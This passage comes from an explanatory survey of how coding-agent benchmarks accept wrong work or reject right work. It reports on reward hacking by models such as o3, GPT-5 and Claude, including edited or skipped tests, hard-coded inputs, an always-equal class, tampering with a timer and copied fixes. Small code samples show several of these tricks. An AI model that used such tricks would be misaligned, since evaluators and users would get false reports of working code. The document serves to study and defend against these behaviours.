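The test still calls the function, so coverage stays the same. The test's name and the number of tests are also unchanged. The test would pass even if a migration error made the function return 5 euros instead of 0. This edit meets FreshBrew's coverage condition and all of MigrationBench's requirements for tests. Emptying the test completely would also satisfy MigrationBench, but it would lower coverage if no other test ran those lines.

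Unchanged coverage is not enough evidence for the conclusion in *Testing Framework Migration with Large Language Models* that the rewritten tests preserved the old ones' behaviour, because coverage would also have stayed the same if a model had dropped some of the assertions.

Agents can make this mistake when they decide whether their own work is finished. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026) examines whether agents update a project's tests after its code has changed. In one task, three tests failed after the change, and another, `unwrap`, still passed but was out of date. Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode all repaired the failing tests, but none updated `unwrap`. Codex CLI also wrote a new test, then stopped once every test passed and coverage was adequate. Neither signal could have shown that `unwrap` was out of date, because it ran and passed throughout. Mutants like those in SWE-ABS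 can expose tests that run code without checking its results.

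## Agents that alter the tests or the grader, 2025 and 2026

Random mutation produced the GenProg programs that deleted the expected outputs or slept through a time limit, but a coding agent can search for such tricks. It reads the tests, sees them fail, and can then edit any file or run any command, often with internet access. This means it can change the checks that decide whether it has succeeded. Some of FreshBrew's agents did so by excluding failing tests or making a test skip itself.

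METR, which evaluates frontier models, reported in June 2025 that models such as OpenAI's o3 were cheating in increasingly sophisticated ways (cited in Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, *ImpossibleBench*, 2025). According to *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated in more than 30% of METR's runs.

That figure isn't a general rate. In November 2025 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its logs of five models on 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks and found only a handful of successful cases. CAISI used a language model to search the logs and had people confirm what the model found, so it may have missed some cases.

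### Four routes to an unearned pass

An agent can fit its work to the tests it sees, either by weakening them or by writing code that handles only their inputs. This version of the web shop's function passes all four tests:

```python
def shipping_fee(total):
    if total in (50, 80):
        return 0
    return 5
```

It still charges for shipping on an order of 60 euros. CAISI found that o4-mini passed five tasks by adding special cases of this kind or by removing checks from the program. In one of those tasks, an assertion failed when a set of keys overlapped with a set of values. The fix suggested in the issue was to remove the duplicates, but o4-mini commented out the assertion.

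A second method is to change the files and settings that the test runner relies on, such as its configuration, helper files and installed libraries. CAISI found o3 trying to make the tests import a newer, installed version of the library instead of the code it was supposed to fix. The tests would then have checked someone else's fix, but the attempts never worked.

An agent can also look up the solution to a task, because SWE-bench uses old bugs whose fixes are already public. In two tasks, o3 downloaded a later version of the library and read how its developers had solved the problem.

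An agent can also change the reported result without altering the tests. In METR's example from RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, o3 replaced the function that the scoring program used to tell the time, so it could make its code appear arbitrarily fast.

### ImpossibleBench: tests that no honest patch can pass

Agents' shortcuts are hard to count because they pass the tests, just as real solutions do. Zhong and colleagues avoided this problem by making the tests contradict the task description, so an agent could pass only by taking a shortcut.

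They did this in two ways. The *one-off* version changes one expected value. The *conflicting* version keeps the original assertion and adds another that contradicts it. Applied to the web shop, the conflicting version would look like this:

```python
def test_large_order():
    assert shipping_fee(80) == 0
    assert shipping_fee(80) == 5
```

Claude Sonnet 4 altered the tests for 349 SWE-bench Verified tasks and 103 puzzles from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers ran the altered tests on the reference patch and the unchanged code, and dropped any test that either version passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones.

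On the SWE-bench tasks, the agents could read and edit the tests. They were instructed not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description. However, they could not end the run early, and after each failed submission they received a report of the failing tests.

| Model | One-off SWE-bench tasks passed | Conflicting SWE-bench tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 54% |
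| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% | 50% |
| o3 | 39% | 49% |

Claude Sonnet 3.7 passed 70% of the one-off tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4 passed 48%. Zhong and colleagues conclude that more capable models generally cheat more, although the two newer Claude models cheated less than Sonnet 3.7. Agents cheated more on tasks that are easy in their original form, perhaps because cheating in a large repository also requires some understanding of the code.

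GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles in an experiment where it had no tools and so couldn't edit the tests. The lack of tools doesn't explain the low rate, because GPT-5 passed 92% of the conflicting puzzles with looser instructions and still no tools.

The methods varied by developer. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, more than 79% of the shortcuts by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder were edits to the tests. GPT-5 and o3 also used three methods that leave the test files untouched. They special-cased the tests' inputs, kept track of earlier calls so that the same input could give a different result the second time, or changed what "equal" means. In one Django task, where a test required an error code to equal two different strings, GPT-5 wrapped the code in an object that equals any string. For the shop, the same trick would be:

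```python
class Fee:
    def __eq__(self, other):
        return True
```

A `Fee` equals 0 and also equals 5, so both assertions pass.

Zhong and colleagues write that any pass implies a shortcut that violates the specification, but one of their own examples doesn't fit. An altered test from the scikit-learn library wrongly required two references to a class to be different. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed the assertion and explained in a comment why the test as given couldn't be right. The agent broke an explicit instruction, but the edited test is correct and the program may be too. The pass rates therefore measure how often agents break the rules to pass, which is more often than they would deliver wrong code.

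These rates also come from an artificial situation. Most real tasks can be solved honestly, and an agent that can solve a task honestly has less reason to cheat.

### Hiding the tests, locking them or changing the instructions

Zhong and colleagues then changed one condition at a time. Hiding the tests brought the pass rate on impossible SWE-bench tasks close to zero, because an agent can't fit its code to a contradictory test it hasn't seen. It also lowered scores on the original tasks. Some of that drop may have occurred because agents had been fitting their code to the visible tests, but some SWE-bench tests require names that an agent can learn only by reading them, so code that is otherwise correct can fail.

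Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them and kept honest scores high. This helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which relied on editing tests. It didn't stop agents from writing special cases for the tests or using objects that compare as equal to everything.

The effect of the prompt on cheating depended on the task. On the conflicting puzzles, the two loosest prompts, which asked for an implementation and forbade changes to the tests, gave cheating rates above 85% for both GPT-5 and o3. A stricter prompt that also told the model to stop and report flawed tests cut the rates to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3, without a significant effect on the original puzzles. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the stricter prompt only lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

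Letting the models end the run by asking for human help worked better there. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Opus 4.1's changed much less. A good part of the cheating measured in OpenAI's models therefore came from a setup that kept returning them to an impossible task. Allowing several submissions had a smaller effect. Averaged over all the models, it raised cheating from 33% to 38% and honest scores on the original tasks from 80% to 83%.

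Meek, Cox and colleagues (October 2026) repeated the puzzle experiment with a newer model, Qwen3.5-27B, in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*. The model passed 27% of the impossible puzzles and solved 75% of the originals. Adding a list of written principles against reward hacking to the prompt cut the pass rate on the impossible puzzles to 2%. The researchers also tried *steering*, which shifts the model's internal activations in a chosen direction while it works. The best version of steering cut the rate to 0%, and the model solved 82% of the originals.

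Meek and colleagues tested only one model, and they expect written principles to become less effective over long runs, in which earlier instructions can drop out of the model's context. Instructions also had only a weak effect on SWE-bench tasks in 2025, which is another reason not to expect 2% in a large repository. Instructions can make cheating rarer, but a grader still needs to give the right result when an agent ignores them.

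### Restoring test files or forbidding edits

A grader can ensure that the tests are unchanged either by rejecting any submission that edits a test or by restoring the official test files before running them.

Restoring the test files before grading makes most edits to them harmless, without anyone having to judge why the agent made them. When CAISI looked for edited tests on SWE-bench Verified, it found agents changing expected outputs, suppressing errors and skipping failing tests. None of these edits affected a score, because the grader had restored the files.

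The protection covers only the files that the grader restores. In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) include this limit in their rules for reviewing a small coding agent that Microsoft researchers trained. If the agent weakens a test in a file that the grader will overwrite, they record it as an attempt at reward hacking that can't have worked. If it weakens a test in any other file, they treat the attempt as potentially effective, because the change survives into grading and may hide a regression.

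The effect of a surviving edit depends on which tests the grader runs. SWE-bench restores every test file it runs, so an edit to another file can affect the verdict only if a restored file uses it, for instance as a helper. A grader that runs the whole test suite has to restore all of it.

Forbidding test edits is simpler to state, but it rejects a lot of ordinary good work. Suppose the web shop raises its shipping fee from 5 to 6 euros. `test_small_order` expects 5 and `test_invoice` expects 25, so a complete patch must update both. Restoring the old versions would be just as wrong, because the correct patch would fail them. SWE-bench avoids this problem because the test files it copies in already have the updated expectations, but a migration benchmark such as MigrationBench has no such files.

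Kim and colleagues judge an edited test by whether the correct fix makes the new assertion true. In sympy-15809, the algebra library SymPy raised an error when a program asked for the minimum of no values, and the reference patch removes that error. An agent that rewrites the test to stop expecting the error is updating it to match the corrected behavior. An edit clearly weakens a test if it deletes an assertion, accepts a wider range of results, or hides something the agent broke.

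Some edits fall in between. They replace one exact expected value with another that matches the agent's own, different fix. If the fix is wrong, the edited test is wrong too, but the agent may have believed both were correct. Kim and colleagues place about five of their judgments near this boundary.

One paper reviewed 2,499 runs on SWE-bench Verified. Simple rules flagged 546 of them, and three language models then confirmed 31 as attempts at reward hacking. That is 1.2% of all runs, although the paper elsewhere gives 2.5% and 3.07%. The most common kind of attempt was weakening a test that the grader would overwrite.

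Kim and colleagues say that none of the attempts succeeded, but they also print a run that did. In django-14122, the agent requested the original pull request from GitHub, received the reference patch, and submitted the same change, with comments that differ mainly in capitalization. The submission passed, and restoring the test files had no effect because the agent hadn't changed them.

### Copied fixes and SWE-Bench Pro

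A copied fix is correct, so no test can catch it, and passing it isn't a false acceptance. But the score no longer shows whether the agent can fix bugs that nobody has fixed yet.

A Git repository can contain *commits*, or saved changes, from before and after a task's starting point. Programmers often read earlier commits to find when a bug appeared, and Kim and colleagues count this as normal debugging. Later commits may contain the fix. A plain history listing normally shows only the earlier commits, but a command that lists every branch can also show the later ones if the benchmark's builders left them in.

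IQuest-Coder-V1's developers reported that the open coding model scored 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. According to Wang, Li and colleagues, the model got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the commit history. aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1* reports that the developers had used outdated copies of the benchmark's environments and corrected the score to 76.2% after a new evaluation.

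Solutions that involved copying made up a quarter of the 81.4% score, or about 20 percentage points, but the corrected score was only 5.2 points lower. If nothing else changed between the two evaluations, the model could solve most of the tasks where it had copied without doing so.

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain), from the coding-tool company Cursor, describes an audit of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-Bench Pro. An AI auditor read each run without being shown whether it had passed, and found that the agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful runs. The agent found the merged pull request or the repaired file on the web in 57% of all runs, and found the fix in the repository's history in 9%. One agent obtained the hidden tests and hard-coded the error message needed to pass them.

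Jain then removed the history, restricted internet access and ran the benchmarks again.

| Model | SWE-Bench Pro, standard | SWE-Bench Pro, restricted | Drop on SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 9.1 points |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 7.5 points |

Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point on either benchmark. In the standard setup, Opus 4.8 Max passed about 637 of the 731 tasks and retrieved the fix in about 400 of those. It passed about 100 fewer tasks under the restrictions, so it could have solved roughly three quarters of those 400 without retrieving the fix.

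Cursor has an interest in this finding because it sells a coding tool and promotes its own private test set, CursorBench, as the better alternative. But its own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro, which makes the finding more credible. The size of the drops also depends on the prompt. Jain saw more attempts at cheating when the instructions told the model to keep working without stopping, which fits the ImpossibleBench finding that giving models a way out can reduce cheating.

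In June 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company did this because some models had copied solutions from the commit history. After the switch, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73. The new tasks differ in many other ways, so copying may explain only part of that change.

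SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed later commits from its environments. Old copies remain in use, though, and IQuest-Coder's developers and Cursor both ran their evaluations on copies made before the fix.

### Isolating the grader

In May 2026 Wang, Li and colleagues reported that BenchJack, their automated auditing tool, could get near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving any tasks. Four defences block most of the ways such a tool, or an agent, can do this.

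A grader can use a fresh environment, applying only the agent's patch to a clean copy of the repository on a clean machine. Anything else the agent did, such as replacing an installed library or leaving a program running, does not carry over. Version 1.1 of DeepSWE moved to this kind of separate verification, according to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*.

A patch can add files that change how the tests run, and restoring the old test files doesn't remove them. The grader can therefore copy over only the files that the task should change, which for the shop's bug is the file containing `shipping_fee`. This can wrongly reject a good solution that adds an unexpected file. Migrations are the hardest case because the agent has to edit `pom.xml`, which also controls the tests, so the grader has to accept that file and check separately which tests ran.

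Some test setups withhold the repository's later history so that the agent can't look up the fix. Jain's setup deletes the whole history, gives the agent a new one with a single commit, and restores the original only for grading. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a similar setup, but the original history stays in the agent's environment under a hidden path, where an agent that searches for it might find it. Neither setup gives the agent the earlier commits in its working repository, though programmers normally use them for debugging. Superconductor, a company that runs coding agents, deletes only the commits made after the task begins, which is closer to real work.

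Blocking the web is harder, because a list of blocked sites can't cover every copy of a public benchmark. The Center for AI Safety blocks GitHub's addresses and warns that its fixes may be incomplete. One of the agents in Jain's audit found a page that displayed the hidden tests and the reference patch. Jain's setup blocks everything except the registries from which programs download their libraries. That may still leave a gap, because in CAISI's tests o3 used such a registry to install the latest version of a library and read the repaired code. To prevent this, the registry would have to offer only versions from before the fix.

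In an ordinary unit test, the program and the test run in the same process, so the program can interfere with the test's clock, comparisons or report. Terminal-Bench 4.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks that Artificial Analysis adopted in November 2026, runs the agent's code during grading as an untrusted user in a separate process. In the shop example, a separate grader could send the program an order total, receive the fee as plain text, and compare the text. An object written to compare equal to everything would not help the program pass, because the grader receives only the characters "0" or "5". The grader must also use its own clock and save its result where the program does not have permission to write.

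None of the four would stop the function that gives free shipping only on orders of exactly 50 or 80 euros, because it is in a permitted file and doesn't copy or interfere with anything. Catching it requires a test the agent hasn't seen, such as one for an order of 60 euros.

Some evaluators also review the agent's recorded steps after a pass. Artificial Analysis has a language model read every passing run on Terminal-Bench, and scores a run zero if the agent changed the tests or obtained the answer from outside. An agent that searches for the answer, finds nothing and then solves the task is not penalized.

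When Zhong and colleagues gave language models records of successful cheating to review, the models caught 86 to 89% of the cases on puzzles but only 42 to 65% on SWE-bench tasks. In one missed case, the task was to make Django stop using an outdated name for a database setting, but the altered test required the outdated name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code to match the test and justified it as backward compatibility, and the reviewing model accepted the explanation.

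## Whether maintainers would accept changes that pass, 2025 and 2026

A patch can do the intended work honestly and still be one that a project's maintainers would send back. Here is another fix for the web shop's bug:

```python
def shipping_fee(total):
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    if total == 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

Code that checks the 50-euro limit in two conditions charges the same fee as the `>=` version on every order, so no test of the fee can distinguish them. A reviewer would probably still ask for a single condition, because anyone who later changes the limit would otherwise have to change it in two places.

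Passing this patch is therefore not a false acceptance. Maintainers reject patches for poor quality as well as wrong behaviour, so the share they reject is not a false-acceptance rate.

### Eighteen tasks from two mature projects

In August 2025 METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two open-source repositories. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with 8 million lines of code, and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool with 100,000 lines. The tasks had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent received the issue and a working development environment, but not the tests the original developer had written.

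The agent passed those tests in 38% of its runs, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's staff then read 15 submissions, each from a different task, after excluding runs in which the agent had found the human solution on GitHub. They judged that none was fit to merge without substantial extra work.

| Fault | 11 submissions that failed the tests | 4 submissions that passed |
|---|---|---|
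| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, linting or typing problems | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

Only one of the four passing submissions had wrong core functionality, making it the only clear false acceptance. The other faults were about as common among passing submissions as among failing ones, which suggests that the tests revealed little about the rest of the work.

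The agent's passing submissions were still useful. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make one mergeable, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on these tasks.

Four passing submissions are too few to support a general rate. Even if half of all passing submissions were mergeable, a random sample of four would have a 1 in 16 chance of containing no mergeable ones. The reviewers also weren't the projects' maintainers, and both projects have stricter standards for tests and documentation than much other software.

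### Maintainers review patches that had passed SWE-bench

METR (2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale and with real maintainers. Four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified, 265 of which had passed the automated grader. The maintainers worked in private copies of their repositories on GitHub, and METR didn't tell them which patches came from a model. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave a main reason.

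The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the reference patches, which their projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treats the 32% rejection rate as noise in the maintainers' decisions and divides every model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's attempts, its adjusted score is 50%.

METR's counts imply that the five models passed the automated grader in about 56% of their attempts. Maintainers would have merged about 21% of all attempts, or 31% after the adjustment. That means they would have merged fewer than four in ten of the passing patches, or roughly half after the adjustment.

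The adjustment is reasonable but uncertain. The reference patches had already been through review, and a maintainer may have recognized some of them. If so, the 68% is too high and the adjusted scores are too low. The gap between the automated and the adjusted human scores ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Pytest and Sphinx had one reviewer each, so part of that variation may come from how strict those reviewers were.

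METR sorted the rejections into wrong core functionality, damage to other code, and poor code quality, though some had no recorded reason. Only the first two are false acceptances by the grader. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the grader far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches functionally wrong. Claude 4 Opus had fewer patches that failed the tests and more that failed only on quality, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

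The studies that added tests to SWE-bench Verified or read its passing patches estimate that no more than about 22% of those patches are wrong. That is too low to explain most of these rejections, unless maintainers notice many faults the studies missed. Much of the gap therefore probably comes from code quality, or from reviewers who would also have rejected some of the human patches.

METR stresses that it has not shown a limit on what the models can do, because the agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer can revise a patch after a maintainer requests changes. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the quality problems. However, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, a fault it had found in all four passing submissions in 2025, so the review was lenient in that respect. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025.

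### How FrontierCode turns a maintainer's standards into checks

In June 2026, Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, released FrontierCode, a benchmark that tries to automate the maintainer's decision. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote 150 tasks for projects they look after. They spent over 40 hours on each task, much of it deciding what a mergeable patch has to satisfy.

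| What a reviewer would ask | How the grader checks it |
|---|---|
| Does the patch solve the problem? | runs hidden tests |
| Does the project still build and follow its formatting rules, and does everything else still work? | runs the project's own commands and requires exit code zero |
| Do the agent's own tests check the change? | runs them on the old code, where they must fail |
| Does the patch leave unrelated code alone? | limits which files it may touch and how many lines it may change |
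| Is the code readable and in keeping with the project? | has a language model score it against written instructions |

The check on tests the agent wrote uses the same rule as the check on target tests. It has a gap because a test that imports a constant found only in the new code fails on the old code no matter what it asserts.

On open-ended tasks, a language model can also adapt the hidden tests to the names the agent chose. An agent that fixed the shop without defining `FREE_FROM` would then not fail for leaving it out.

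The maintainer marks each criterion as either a *blocker*, meaning that failing it would stop a merge, or a lesser sign of quality. A patch passes if it meets every blocker, and its score is then the share of all criteria it meets, weighted by importance. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero.

A task from jsonschema, a C++ project, shows what a blocker can add to the tests. The agent has to write a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning the program prints. Some warnings run over several lines. In shortened form, these are the version the maintainer wants and the version Claude Opus 4.8 kept writing:

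```cpp
// accepted
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes identifiers.\n"
              << "References may break.\n";

// rejected
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "References may break.\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, so both would pass a test of the output. But if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, the second version will put the first line in the file and the other on the screen. The rejection is right if success means a patch the maintainer would merge, but wrong if success means only that the program behaves as requested.

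Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest in June, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has stricter criteria and larger tasks.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |

SWE-2 was close behind the leaders on the older version but is far behind them on 2.0. The reference solutions in 2.0 also change 67% more files on average, so the scores can't show how much of the drop comes from the stricter criteria.

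Lu and colleagues acknowledge that designing such criteria is subjective, so they take several precautions. Each task's author tries to pass it with a deliberately bad solution, then writes a valid solution of a different kind to see whether the grader rejects it. The author also writes four solutions of different quality to check that the scores spread out. Cognition reports that the result is 81% fewer errors. In one place this figure refers to false acceptances compared with SWE-Bench Pro, and in another to all misclassifications compared with other leading benchmarks. Keeping the tasks private protects them from copying but makes the figure hard for outsiders to check. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page, for example, takes its results from Cognition's leaderboard.

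### SWE-CoWork: most tests passed, few assignments finished

A reviewer may also send work back because part of it is missing. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) measures such omissions with executable tests alone and does not assess style. Each of its 101 assignments puts the agent in a simulated company with 26 colleagues, who know different things about what the software should do. According to KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (2026), the agent starts with a note of about 200 words, and the important requirements are spread over six colleagues on average. The agent has to ask for them, resolve contradictions, write the code and hand it over. Hidden tests then check whether the code meets the requirements.

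The two leading models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, passed about 63% of the target tests but completed fewer than 8% of the 101 assignments (eight and seven, respectively). A low completion rate is expected when an assignment counts only if everything in it works. For example, an agent with an independent 63% chance of meeting each of six requirements would meet all six about 6% of the time.

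But independence can't be the whole explanation. When Xuan gave GPT-6 Astra the complete requirements at the start, the share of target tests it passed rose by about 16 points. If requirements were independent, that gain would raise the completion rate in the six-requirement example from 6% to 24%, but the actual completion rate didn't change. Most assignments probably contain at least one requirement that the agent fails to implement even when that requirement is stated at the start.

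Agents also missed requirements. Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues had, in part because agents didn't follow up when a colleague put off a question. Of the requirements that agents reported as completed, 31% failed their tests.

These failures concern behaviour, so they are problems of correctness rather than taste. The 63% and the 8% describe the same work, and which figure matters depends on whether a partial result is useful. The 63% may matter a lot to a team that will finish the job by hand.

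The pattern is similar in *PACE-Bench*, which uses work from company codebases. Experts checked 750 acceptance points for its 43 tasks, or about 17 per task (*When Coding Agents Outpace Review*, 2026). The best agent met all the points in 14.0% of tasks. The automated evaluator agreed with an independent consensus of experts in 95.2% of its judgments, which is high for a single point but leaves room for error when a task has about 17.

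### What a pass should mean

Cognition argues that correct code is now the minimum and that a benchmark should measure whether a maintainer would merge the patch. The best argument for this is the work maintainers must do to fix a patch's other problems. A company that reads a 60% score on SWE-bench Verified as the share of its issues an agent can close will be disappointed if reviewers send back half of those patches. METR adds that models trained to pass tests may get better at passing tests without making developers more productive.

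One argument for judging correctness alone is that reviewers disagree. Maintainers in METR's second study rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged, so a grader that copied one reviewer's decisions would fail much work that another would accept. Standards also differ between projects. A prototype, for example, may not need the documentation that stdlib-js requires. METR says some conventions might matter less when AI systems maintain the code, though it considers this somewhat unlikely.

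Tests run quickly, and anyone can reuse them on a new model without paying a reviewer. SWE-bench took its tests from existing pull requests, whereas FrontierCode needed more than 6,000 hours of maintainers' time for 150 tasks. FrontierCode also runs automatically once the maintainers have written the criteria, but it relies on a language model for part of the verdict. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (2026) points out that researchers have yet to validate how well scores of this kind measure quality. It asks for similar evidence before anyone treats a pass rate as a measure of general engineering ability.

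Reporting correctness and acceptability separately removes much of this disagreement. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* reports both for 100 tasks from 12 open-source projects. Its *basic solve rate* is the share of runs that pass all the behavioural checks. To count towards the *tasteful solve rate*, a patch must also meet written criteria for the task, avoid bloat, follow the project's practices and compare reasonably well with an expert's solution. Two language models judge the last two criteria. Snorkel AI set the thresholds for these judgements low and calibrated them against human reviewers.

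| Model | Basic | Tasteful | Share of correct runs that also pass on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.1% | 34.7% | 56% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 56.4% | 27.7% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 36.8% | 27.4% | 74% |

Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Terra do equally well on the combined measure, but they fail for different reasons. Gemini 4 Argon solves many more of the problems, but half of those runs fail on quality. GPT-5.6 Terra solves far fewer, and most of its correct solutions are acceptable. FrontierCode's scores would not show this difference, because a patch scores zero whether it crashes the program or fails a blocking style criterion.

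*sudo L7* (2026) tests whether agents can do the work of very senior engineers. An agent whose code works can still fail because it didn't warn about a risk or overstated one result in its report. But the benchmark stores the verdict on each criterion with a label for what that criterion tests, so someone who cares only about working code can recalculate the scores using only the criteria that test it.

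## Audits of 2026: tests that reject correct work

Few people read the patches that fail a benchmark, so a test that rejects correct work can go unnoticed for years. OpenAI has searched for such tests three times. Its 2024 review produced SWE-bench Verified. An audit in February 2026 led it to drop that benchmark and recommend SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation after another audit in July.

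### The review behind SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 Python developers screened 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. Three developers gave each task two ratings from 0 to 3, one for how vague its description was and one for how likely its target tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale or reported another major problem. Developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped 68.3% of the tasks in total and chose 500 of the roughly 540 that remained.

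One of the rejected tasks was scikit-learn-14520. A user noticed that a function ignored its `copy` argument and asked whether they were missing something. An agent might reasonably make the argument work, but the target test requires a warning that the argument is deprecated, in the exact words the developers agreed on while discussing the pull request.

GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the full benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so OpenAI probably removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

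Many people thought the flaws in the tests had largely been fixed. Brand and Denain (2025) estimated in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that 5 to 10% of the tasks were flawed. They reviewed 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five submissions had solved and found 14 invalid. That rate across all 85 tasks would make about 6% of the benchmark invalid. They reached 10% by extending the rate to tasks that only one or two submissions had solved.

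### The 138 tasks that o3 could not reliably solve

For the February 2026 audit, OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on SWE-bench Verified and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task.

| Flaw | Share of the 138 | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests enforce details of one implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check features the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
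| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

OpenAI chose these tasks because a model had trouble with them, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, and did not examine the other 362.

The pylint task with the unguessable function name, pylint-4551, belongs in the first row. Pylint comes with a tool called pyreverse that draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user complained that it ignored type hints, so that for `a: str = None` the diagram didn't show that `a` holds text. A programmer could fix this in several places. The original developer put the work into a new function, and a test file imports it:

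```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

A failed import blocks every test in the file, including any that look only at the finished diagram.

The second row includes sympy-18199. SymPy's `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for numbers whose *n*th power leaves the same remainder as *a* when divided by *p*. According to the issue, it misses the answer 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*, as in `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`. The pull request that fixed this also closed two other issues and extended the function to values of *p* that aren't prime. The agent receives only the first issue, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI's models often fixed the reported bug but failed the tests for the rest. A good pylint patch would pass if a function were renamed, whereas passing here would require the agent to resolve two issues it hadn't been given.

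### An estimate for all 500 tasks

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, examined all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They gave two language models each task's description and tests, asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass, and flagged the task if both models answered no. On tasks where earlier evidence had settled the answer, this procedure caught 89% of those with over-strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of those with fair tests. Across the full benchmark, it flagged 117 tasks, or 23%.

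In django-16667, a date field in a web form crashed when someone submitted an enormous year. The issue asks only that it stop crashing. Here are two ways to handle the error, in simplified form:

```python
# a reasonable fix
except OverflowError:
    return f"{year}-{month}-{day}"

# what the test requires
except OverflowError:
    return "0-0-0"
```

The first version returns what the user typed, as the field already does for other invalid dates. It fails the test.

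To check the flags by running code, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the tests of the flagged tasks, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the target tests. Of these, 61% now passed. Some of them are surely wrong, because looser tests accept more incorrect patches as well as more correct ones. When the model was made to loosen the tests of tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed, and most of the passing patches that Aggarwal and Hu inspected had missed a related case.

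Counting every rescued patch as correct, which gives an upper limit, would add 33 to 60 tasks to each of the top 30 submissions, or up to 12 percentage points. SWE-ABS lowered the top score by 16.6 points by rejecting wrong patches that had passed, so the two kinds of error on this benchmark may be similar in size.

### Models that remember the fix

A strict test favors models that saw the original fix in training. Suppose the web shop's tests import `FREE_FROM`. A model that has read the shop's later code may define that constant from memory and pass, while an equally capable model that has never seen the code fixes the bug with `>=` and fails because it didn't define the constant. With a fair test, having seen the code would still help, but a model that hadn't could also pass.

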